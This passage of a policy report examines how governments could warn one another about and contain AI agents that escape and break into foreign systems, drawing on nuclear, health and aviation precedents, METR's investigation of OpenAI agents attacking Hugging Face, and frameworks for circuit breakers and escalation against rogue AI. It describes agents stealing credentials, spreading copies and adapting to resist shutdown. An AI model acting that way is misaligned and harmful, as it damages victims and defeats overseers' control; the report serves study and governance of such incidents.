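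3. A federal agency takes charge. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks with China, while the technical expertise is mostly elsewhere, including at CAISI, the government's AI testing institute. Each agency could reasonably assume that another one was dealing with the matter.
4. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough. Stolen hospital passwords could lead to deaths or to nothing at all. Without an agreed threshold, a cautious official will ask a superior, who may not be available until Monday.
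5. Someone writes the message. If the agent got in through a flaw that nobody has repaired, the hospital needs to know about the flaw, but Chinese state hackers could use the same information against American hospitals. China has since 2021 required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within two days, which makes American officials warier still. They could argue for days about how much to include.
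6. Someone in Beijing reads it. A message to He's trade staff would have to find its way to the cyber authorities at the weekend. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email, and that was a message from a friendly country.
7. Chinese investigators decide whether to believe it. They might suspect that the Americans are disguising an espionage operation as an accident, perhaps because somebody has caught it. They would want the agent's records, which contain the company's trade secrets, and the company or the US government might refuse.
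8. Beijing replies. Officials there may hesitate to admit that the hospital had noticed nothing for three weeks, or may simply see no obligation to answer.

The first five steps all take place in the United States, so even a perfect channel would speed up only the last three. This is a good reason to want domestic reporting rules as well. The channel is still worth having, because without it someone would have to find a contact in China after the fifth step.

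Some of the delays are easy to reduce. A first message could contain only the victim's name, the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, whether the company has stopped the agent, and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. Details of the flaw could follow once the software's maker had fixed it. The recipient could promise to confirm receipt within an hour and to say within a day whether it had found the victim. None of this would require either side to trust the other's explanation.

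The seventh step is harder. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The best reassurance available is probably a warning sent before the victim notices anything, which is much more convincing than one sent after the victim has complained, because a spy has little reason to announce a break-in that nobody has found.

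The victim of an attack may well notice it first. In that case, China would need to ask the United States about an unexplained attack from American servers before anyone in Washington knew there was anything to report. Bessent's description of the channel covers warnings but not such questions.

### Earlier lines between rivals

Officials have been setting up lines of this kind for more than sixty years. The main ones differ most in what they ask of the recipient:

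| Arrangement | Who is at each end | When to use it | What the recipient owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | The two leaders, through operators | Any emergency | Prompt delivery to its leader |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Mainly the hotline | Possible accidental detonations and alarms in warning systems | No fixed reply |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | US State Department; Soviet, later Russian, defence ministry | Missile launches and arms control notices | Depends on the treaty concerned |
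| US–Russia cyber measures, 2013 | The same centres, cyber response teams, and White House and Kremlin officials | Worrying cyber incidents | No public duty to reply |
| US–China cyber understanding, 2015 | Law enforcement and security ministries | Requests for help with malicious cyber activity | A timely response and progress updates |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | Undisclosed | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | Undisclosed |

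The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow shows that a line can work without a rule for when to use it. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had taken about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments responded by setting up a teleprinter link, which operators on both sides tested constantly. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship, so the Soviets did not have to guess the purpose of the flights. The US or China could similarly use an AI channel to explain an AI agent's intrusion that might otherwise look like an attack.

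But the hotline connected leaders and suited events they could recognise as emergencies. Most break-ins like those of 2026 would be too small for it.

The 1971 agreement is a closer model for AI incidents. It committed each government to improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. Both had to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if either could create the same risk. Each could ask the other for information about an unexplained event.

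Nearly all of this carries over to AI. The equivalents would be duties to improve containment, to warn, and to stop the agent, along with a right to ask for information. The agreement did not require a party to prove intent before sending a message. The comparison is weakest on detection, because governments kept their nuclear weapons under military guard, while private companies run AI agents and may not know that one has escaped.

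The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988 to handle the routine part of the work. Their duty officers exchange fixed-format notices about missile launches and other matters that treaties require them to report. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to give notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. Routine messages seem to continue through bad relations more reliably than talks between ministers, perhaps because neither side concedes anything by sending them.

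In 2013 the United States and Russia added cyber incidents to the centres' work and set up a separate voice line between a White House official and a Kremlin official. The main test of the arrangement came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a warning through the centres about Russian interference in the American election. American officials said Russia confirmed receipt but gave no substantive answer until after the election, when it denied the accusation. The equipment worked, but a warning channel can do little when the message accuses the recipient of acting deliberately.

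The 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi is the most direct precedent, and on paper it went further than the 2026 channel. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to benefit its companies, or to knowingly support such theft. Each also promised to respond in good time to the other's requests for information and help with malicious cyber activity, to investigate such activity coming from its territory as far as its laws allowed, and to report back on progress. They agreed to hold ministerial meetings twice a year and to set up a hotline for stalled requests.

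It is unclear how much the understanding achieved. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The dialogue changed name and format in 2017 and then lapsed. The rules on requests are the part worth copying, because they specified what the recipient of a message had to do, though the promise not to steal attracted most of the attention.

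### Calls that nobody answered

China has several times declined to use existing communication lines when the United States wanted to talk. In May 1999, a year after the two countries set up a hotline between their presidents, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week. Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that calls on a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

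If that explanation is right, Chinese officials probably treat a conversation with a minister as a political concession, to be withheld when relations are bad. A line between Bessent and He would then be unreliable when a misunderstood intrusion would be most dangerous. Officials may also fail to answer simply because they risk saying the wrong thing before the leadership has decided on a position.

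A written notice to a duty officer avoids much of this difficulty, because the officer can confirm receipt without expressing any view. China has also been willing to notify the United States when no treaty between them required it, as it did before launching an intercontinental ballistic missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But it may be less willing to report an accident, which is much more embarrassing than a planned test.

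### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to work on the National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. According to VOA, he argues that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that such close competition complicates any cooperation. He still thinks the talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

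Events in November support McGuire. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The summit's main announcement was an action plan for better relations, with no details or timetable. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the same article, is harsher, saying that China aimed in all three of the year's summits to keep "dragging things out". If so, a vague channel would suit Beijing, though the Americans have not published any rules for it either.

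Melanie Sisson expects no breakthrough but argues that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start with a smaller step that he calls "the low-hanging fruit", a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. There is some evidence that the two governments can keep such a conversation separate from their disputes. Huxiu reports that on 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models, and China still attended the New York talks.

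McGuire and Sisson disagree less than they appear to, because he is describing what the relationship can support now and she is describing what might develop from it. The missing details (a staffed office at each end, a short standard message, confirmation of receipt, a weekly test) fit within McGuire's limit, because neither government would have to give up technology or accept restrictions on its companies. Bresnick's conversation would be worth having, but it would not help the hospital in Chengdu hear about its passwords any sooner. Triolo's caution matters more here. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well each side protects sensitive information, which is another reason to keep the first message short.

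History only partly supports Sisson. The 1963 hotline led to the 1971 agreement and then to the risk reduction centres, while the 2015 understanding, which started with more detailed promises, broke down within a few years. The Americans and Soviets took eight years to get from the hotline to an agreement on which accidents to report over it, and another sixteen to create the centres. Negotiators in Miami will not have that long if AI models continue to improve at hacking as fast as AISI has measured.

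## Duties to notify and share information among many states

A direct line between Washington and Beijing does not help Australia or India when an American company's agent breaks into a system in either country. They need rules on notifying and sharing information that many states accept. Governments have had such rules for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes for decades, and an AI agreement could copy much from them. But those rules work best when outsiders can discover an accident for themselves, which is much harder with AI agents.

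### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation that morning. On 26 September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

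The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) was negotiated and took effect very quickly for a treaty. The negotiators could work from guidelines on reporting such accidents that the IAEA had published the year before. The treaty also needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October.

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) lists the facilities and activities covered, including reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel. The duty to notify applies when an accident involving one of these releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance for another State". It applies even without proof that the radiation has harmed anyone. The duty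 covers accidents at private companies as well as state facilities.

The government concerned must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the accident affects or may affect. The first message gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. The IAEA passes it on to all the parties, its own members and any other state at risk. A fuller message must follow promptly, with whatever the government knows about:

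- the facility and the assumed or established cause
- the kind and amount of material released
- the weather, which determines where the material will go
- radiation measurements
- protective measures outside the site
- how the release will probably develop

The government then has to send updates and, as far as it reasonably can, answer questions from affected states. Recipients can use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. Each party must also name a contact point available at all times.

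The Convention does not mention military facilities. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems broad enough to include a reactor on a submarine, though a navy might dispute that reading. Nuclear weapons are not on its list of covered facilities and activities. Article 3 allows governments to report other nuclear accidents but doesn't require it, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said that they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons. An AI agreement could likewise list the civilian activities it covers and leave other reporting to each government's discretion, which would avoid a long argument about intelligence agencies. However, other states would then be notified of an agent's escape from a military laboratory only if the government responsible chose to report it.

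The treaty cannot force a government to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists used the measurements and weather records to trace the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant in Russia. Russia denied it. Other countries could still check that the dose was harmless and identify a likely source without Russia's help.

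### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations set a firmer deadline than "forthwith" by giving governments 24 hours to notify WHO after they assess an event. Officials should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a warning can take up to three days after they receive the report, the same as New York's limit for AI companies. Every government has a national focal point, an office that WHO can contact at any hour.

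WHO can act on reports from doctors, newspapers or other governments without waiting for a country to notify it. It can ask the country concerned to verify the reports, and that country has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply. If the country refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other governments what it knows.

The first weeks of COVID-19 tested both rules. On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals an internal notice about pneumonia cases with no known cause. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a notice on the city health commission's website and from an online disease-alert service. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. A Chinese government laboratory had sequenced the virus by 2 January, but no genome became public until 11 January.

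The Associated Press, which obtained internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings, blamed the delays on tight control of information and on competition within China's public health system. On 3 January, the national health authorities had told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. A 24-hour reporting deadline does little to prevent such delays if an organisation can put off deciding that it has something to report.

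Governments also have a reason to keep quiet if they expect other countries to respond to a report with restrictions. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists had identified it. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that reported an escaped agent might similarly find other countries suspending its companies' products. To discourage this, members of an AI agreement could promise not to restrict a product just because its developer's government sent a warning. They should still be able to act on what the warning says, since a model that keeps breaking into hospitals' computer systems may need to be withdrawn.

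The United States might be unwilling to give an international body such a role. It rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations and left WHO in January 2026.

### Air accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets out how countries investigate aircraft accidents and share what they find. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. Each can send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and see all relevant evidence. The investigators should publish their final report within a year if they can.

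The investigation's only purpose is to prevent another accident, and it may not assign blame or liability. Courts can still do so in separate proceedings, but the authorities may release cockpit recordings and witness statements for use outside the investigation only if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Gomez and colleagues note that the no-blame rule also covers near misses. Pilots and engineers are more likely to describe their own mistakes if what they say will not be used to convict them.

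The rule would suit AI because developers found most of the 2026 cases through their own searches. But it would have to be limited to protecting what a company tells investigators, because immunity for the break-in itself would give the company less reason to secure its sandboxes.

Annex 13 also shows the danger of letting an interested party lead an investigation. In January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran led the investigation because the crash happened there, and it did not send the flight recorders to France to be read until July.

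### What carries over to AI

The next table compares these arrangements with the situation for AI agents.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually has the facts first | A licensed plant operator | Hospitals and laboratories | Investigators at the crash site | A private developer, often in another country |
| Deadline for telling other states | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Minimum delay | None |
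| How outsiders can find out | Radiation monitors | Patients, samples and press reports | Wreckage | The victim may notice an intrusion, but often not who caused it |

Much of the nuclear convention would need only small changes to cover AI agents. The adapted agreement could require a government to give notice when an agent under its jurisdiction has entered, or may have entered, a computer system in another country without permission. As in the original, the duty would cover private companies, governments would send a short message first and a fuller one later, and every member would keep a contact point open at all times. The agreement could start with three states.

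The bottom row of the table shows the most serious difference. Sweden discovered without Soviet cooperation that a reactor was burning somewhere to the south-east. But an AI agent reaches its target through rented servers and stolen accounts, so the victim sees addresses that may belong to an innocent cloud company. Neither of the victims that Anthropic contacted in July had noticed anything. A treaty on AI incidents would be more useful than the nuclear one, because the victim may have no other way of finding out. It would also be easier to break, because nobody may ever notice that a government failed to report an incident.

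A central office with a power like WHO's to question governments could partly make up for this. A victim or a security company would report an unexplained intrusion to the office, which would ask the countries with frontier developers whether any of those developers' agents had been involved. Each country would have 24 hours to reply, even if only to say that its companies were checking. If such an office had asked about Hugging Face's announcement in July, OpenAI might have checked its logs several days earlier. A dishonest government could still answer no, but it would be making a specific false statement that later evidence might expose.

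The other difference is that a company is the first to know about an AI incident. Nuclear operators are licensed and answer to regulators, who learn of an accident quickly and can demand details. The United States has no equivalent system for AI, so a convention would depend on the same domestic reporting rules as the US–China channel.

Aviation's division of roles also needs changing for AI incidents. After a plane crash, most of the evidence is in the country where it happened. After an AI break-in, the victim's country has the server logs, but the records of the agent's instructions, reasoning and other targets are on the developer's machines. The victim's country would therefore depend on foreign records if it led the investigation, while the developer's country would be investigating one of its own most valuable companies. A joint investigation in which each country is entitled to see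 the other's evidence seems the best option.

### What to share, and with whom

Not everyone needs the same information after an incident, and most of it does not need to be public. A workable division might look like this:

| Information | Who needs it | When | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and the task it was doing | The victim's government and AI security institutes | First message | Official use only until the developer publishes it |
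| Signs of intrusion, such as network addresses, account names and times | The victim and computer emergency response teams | First message | Circulation among response teams |
| Affected services and stolen credentials | The owner of each service | First message | Each owner sees only its own entry |
| Logs of the agent's commands and reasoning | Investigators from both countries | Within weeks | Reading on the developer's premises, with redacted copies to take away |
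| Fixes for flaws and failed safeguards | Users of the software and other developers | As soon as a fix exists | Public once users have had time to install it |

The model's name can matter a great deal. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. A foreign ministry that used GPT-5.6 Sol would have wanted to know that the model was involved and that OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber filters for the test.

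The list of affected services is urgent because one break-in can lead to others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. The owners could have cancelled those credentials within minutes of a warning, without seeing any logs.

Logs are the most sensitive information to share. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, so the victim already had a detailed record of what the agents did on its servers. The developer's logs also show why the agents did it and where else they went, but they can contain attack methods, customers' data and details of how the model works.

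Computer security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to set such restrictions. A sender marks a message red if only the named recipients may see it, amber if they may share it within their organisations and with clients who need it, green if it may go to the wider security community, and clear if anyone may see it. The labels have no legal force, and a rival's intelligence service would ignore them. A treaty could also require states to use the information only for protection and repair, but that would be difficult to enforce too. It is safer to send a rival only information that would do little damage if it leaked.

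### A trial of outside investigation

The August study of the Hugging Face break-in was a small example of how an international investigation might work. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on it at OpenAI. The day before they reached their agreement with the company, METR published what it thought a thorough investigation needs. That proposal, as summarised by The Decoder, can be compared with what happened.

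| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
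| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, if possible | None |

OpenAI was fairly generous within these limits. It originally planned one two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. A foreign government that received only the first version would have had a much poorer account, which is a good reason for any agreement to require updates.

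The investigation did not cover several things that another state would want to know. The agreed period ended on 13 July, but the agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators also did not assess whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, which is the most important question for a government trying to find out whether its own systems were attacked.

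They also depended on OpenAI's technology. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from one chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They found no sign that it had lied but could not rule this out. OpenAI's cyber filters hindered the analysis until the company lifted them. The work used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A small country's response team would struggle to pay for that, and an agreement might have to provide a shared fund or neutral analysis tools.

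OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some details of how it trained the main model and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the omissions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, although they stand by their findings. Any investigator who needs the company's permission to come back will have the same worry, whereas the representatives that Annex 13 provides for have a right to be there.

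Access has improved since then, at least at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture.

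These are still private arrangements. They give Australia or India no right to ask METR a question, and Anthropic could decline to renew them.

### The risk of giving away secrets

The worry about trade secrets grows when reports go to many states. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, illustrates this worry, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The 11-week study was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

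Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is strong for research methods but much weaker for a list of network addresses and stolen passwords, from which a competitor would learn almost nothing about building a better model.

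Warning other states about unrepaired flaws is harder, because the warning could help attackers, as in the Chengdu example. Security researchers deal with this by telling the software's maker first and publishing later. An AI agreement could also release information in stages. The first message to other states would name the affected product and suggest a temporary protection, such as disconnecting it, without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Even the product's name would give a skilled attacker a hint, so the sender might sometimes have to choose between warning everyone and warning only the known victims.

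Describing what an agent did in a message also reveals something about its capability. But a developer has already lost some of that secrecy once its agent has attacked someone else's computers. Hugging Face, for example, published a forensic account without needing anything from OpenAI.

Storing many reports in one place also creates a target for theft. METR holds confidential material from several AI companies, and attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) says that the consequences were limited but that it treated both incidents as near misses. An international office would be a more attractive target. It could keep only the short notices and leave the logs with the developers, so a thief would get a list of incidents but not the methods behind them.

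METR's terms with Anthropic included a provision worth copying, which gave METR the right to say whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. A government that withheld details from a warning could likewise be required to say so and to explain why in general terms. The recipient would then know that the warning was incomplete.

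### The routes that already exist

Governments could build partly on existing channels, the oldest of which is between computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks. The first team was set up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a student's self-copying program spread across the early internet much further than he intended. More than 700 teams now belong to FIRST, an international association through which they find and trust one another. They already exchange signs of intrusion across borders, often within hours. If OpenAI had written to Australia's national team instead of Services Australia, the right people would probably have heard sooner. The teams' main limitation is that they mostly share information voluntarily and have no power over AI developers.

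Police have a separate network, supported by the G7 group of large industrial democracies, with round-the-clock contact points in dozens of countries. These contact points can ask one another to preserve electronic evidence before somebody deletes it. They could help preserve an escaped agent's logs, but the network exists for criminal investigations, and treating every escaped agent as a suspected crime would make companies less willing to share information.

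The United Nations opened a directory of contact points for cyber incidents in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical expert. Unlike most other routes, the directory is open to every UN member, so it could connect the United States with China, India or a small country that has no AI industry. Its use is voluntary, and nobody has to answer within a fixed time. In July 2025, UN members agreed to create a permanent mechanism for discussing the security of computer networks, with yearly plenary meetings and two working groups. The mechanism is a forum for negotiation and would not handle emergencies, but it could be a good place to agree on an AI warning format. Its decisions require consensus, so any one government can block a proposal.

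AI security institutes have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested agents together and published shared views on how to run automated tests. They have technical knowledge that diplomats lack and would be the best people to interpret a developer's logs. But the group focuses on testing methods and has no public duty to warn. China and India were not among its founding members.

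The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is the most useful document for this purpose. It lists 29 items for describing an AI incident, which governments can adapt to their own laws. If California, the EU and Australia all used it, a report to one could serve as a notice to the others without being rewritten, but the framework does not create a channel for sending the reports. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, from 2023, encourages companies to share information about incidents, and the OECD collects their public answers on how they apply it. Those answers describe company policies, so they do not provide timely warning of break-ins.

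The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Australia, on 22 indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Only seven had relatively stable arrangements for warning other countries about AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Six had them for reporting incidents and near misses at home. By contrast, 14 took part in international bodies, shared standards and exchanges of testing methods.

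The figures are based on public information up to 31 August 2026, so they would not reflect confidential arrangements or the agreements made that autumn. The researchers also combined notification, case sharing and exercises in a single indicator, so the score alone doesn't show how many countries could send a warning. They chose the 24 countries partly because enough information about them was public, and they advise against applying the results to others. Governments that publish less could well be less prepared.

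The World Internet Conference recommends common reporting fields, specialist contact points, response deadlines and joint exercises. It cites a multinational exercise that WHO ran in April 2026, in which countries practised exchanging information and moving staff during a simulated outbreak. A similar exercise for AI incidents would be inexpensive and could start before any treaty. One government would send a fictional warning about an escaped agent through the UN directory on a Saturday night, and the others would record how long it took to reach somebody who could disconnect a server. The first attempt would probably go badly, but it is better to discover problems in an exercise than during a real break-in.

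## Help and containment across borders

After a government is warned that an AI agent has escaped, somebody still has to stop the agent. If it is running on servers in several countries, people with authority over those servers have to act in each country. The victim's government can ask them to act but can rarely order them to.

This mattered little in the best documented cases of 2026, because the companies and AISI controlled the models and could stop the agents by stopping the run. They could not undo what the agents had left elsewhere, such as the malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems. An agent would be harder to stop if its model ran on rented servers abroad, from a copy of its weights. Anyone can already set this up with an open-weight model, and no developer could switch it off.

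### Five tasks in several countries

Containing such an agent involves five tasks, which depend on different people:

| Task | Who can usually do it | What gets in the way abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Find the copies | Cloud providers, victims and security companies | No government may search another country's servers without permission |
| Cut network access | The provider or network operator | Innocent customers may share the connection |
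| Suspend accounts and computing | The provider under its contract, or an authority that can give it orders | The provider may want an order from its own government |
| Preserve evidence | The provider, at the request of police | Records may disappear before a request arrives |
| Confirm that nothing remains | Investigators in every country involved | One country's mistake can undo everyone's work |

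Containing an agent can conflict with tracing it. Switching off a server is quick but may erase its memory, which could show where else the agent had gone. The victim's government will probably want the server off at once, while investigators will want to copy the memory first. If the server is abroad, the official who decides may have no responsibility for the victim.

Confirming that no copy of an escaped agent remains requires every country's help, because a single surviving copy could spread again. Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, returned after an international takedown. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of hundreds of its servers, and in April they used the network itself to delete the program from victims' machines. Its human operators had rebuilt it by November, and a capable enough AI agent might be able to rebuild itself without human help.

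### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. An accidental loss of control ends once somebody breaks the links between the systems involved. The tools for this are circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people set up beforehand and can easily reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast.

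In an adversarial loss of control, the AI system adapts to whatever people do to stop it. He recommends escalation in these cases, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. More drastic measures need approval from more senior officials.

He divides both kinds of response into three classes, according to how much essential infrastructure they would restrict:

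| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Circuit breakers (accidental) | Escalation (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor, at most one facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against the system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
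| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of their infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

Governments should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. Class 2 could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity is in imminent danger of losing power to AI altogether.

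Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising it. A contained system can do no more harm for the moment, but it may have hidden dormant copies on other people's devices. If engineers restore service before removing these copies, they will have to contain the system again. He suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" and keeping them in it until the checks are complete.

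The framework is less settled than it looks in the table. Gruetzemacher lists circuit breakers for Class 2 but also writes that they generally don't suit it, because a false alarm would do so much damage. He also concedes that he has not explained how responders would tell an accidental incident from an adversarial one, which they need to do before they can choose a response.

Gruetzemacher calls the lack of discussion of international coordination one of the framework's most significant limitations. He accepts that a country could manage a major incident spread across borders only by cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He mentions "pre-negotiated protocols" for separating countries' infrastructure, but doesn't say what they would contain.

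His classes also measure damage to infrastructure, which is a poor guide to when a government needs foreign help. An agent running on one rented server in each of three countries would probably fall into Class 0, for which he lists no international help. Yet a victim in a fourth country could not shut down any of the servers. Most requests for foreign help may therefore concern incidents too small for his international measures.

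### RAND's work on emergency responses

RAND, a US research institute, has studied both ordinary preparations and extreme measures. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider firewalls and other ordinary security tools essential but possibly insufficient.

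They want developers to prepare fast and flexible containment measures and to practise escalating an incident. They also want governments to share more information, including by tracking computing resources. This would help with the first of the five tasks, which Gruetzemacher's framework omits because it starts after detection. According to Gruetzemacher, a separate 2025 outline by Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, focuses on the institutions and governance that a response would need. The two RAND studies are more useful to a ministry starting from nothing, while his framework gives more detail on which measure fits which emergency.

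Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice, if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He examined three options and found none of them reliable:

- Nuclear explosions in space would send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Strong pulses over a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions. They could cripple the power grids people needed to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike.
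- An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems. The internet has so many separate routes and owners that a complete shutdown is probably impossible.
- Specialised AI programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. They remain speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

Authority over the internet is also more scattered than the American position in AI might suggest. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 cooperated to contain an AI system, a capable one could probably connect to other computers without using the names.

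Vermeer chose these options because one country might conceivably carry them out alone, yet he ends by calling for coordination before a crisis. He notes that if authorities can identify specific targets, a more limited measure, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better. If those data centres are abroad, this requires another government's consent.

### Legal routes for asking another state to act

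The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident dates from the same day in 1986 as the notification convention. A party can ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. The state it asks must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The IAEA keeps a register of experts and equipment that governments are willing to send.

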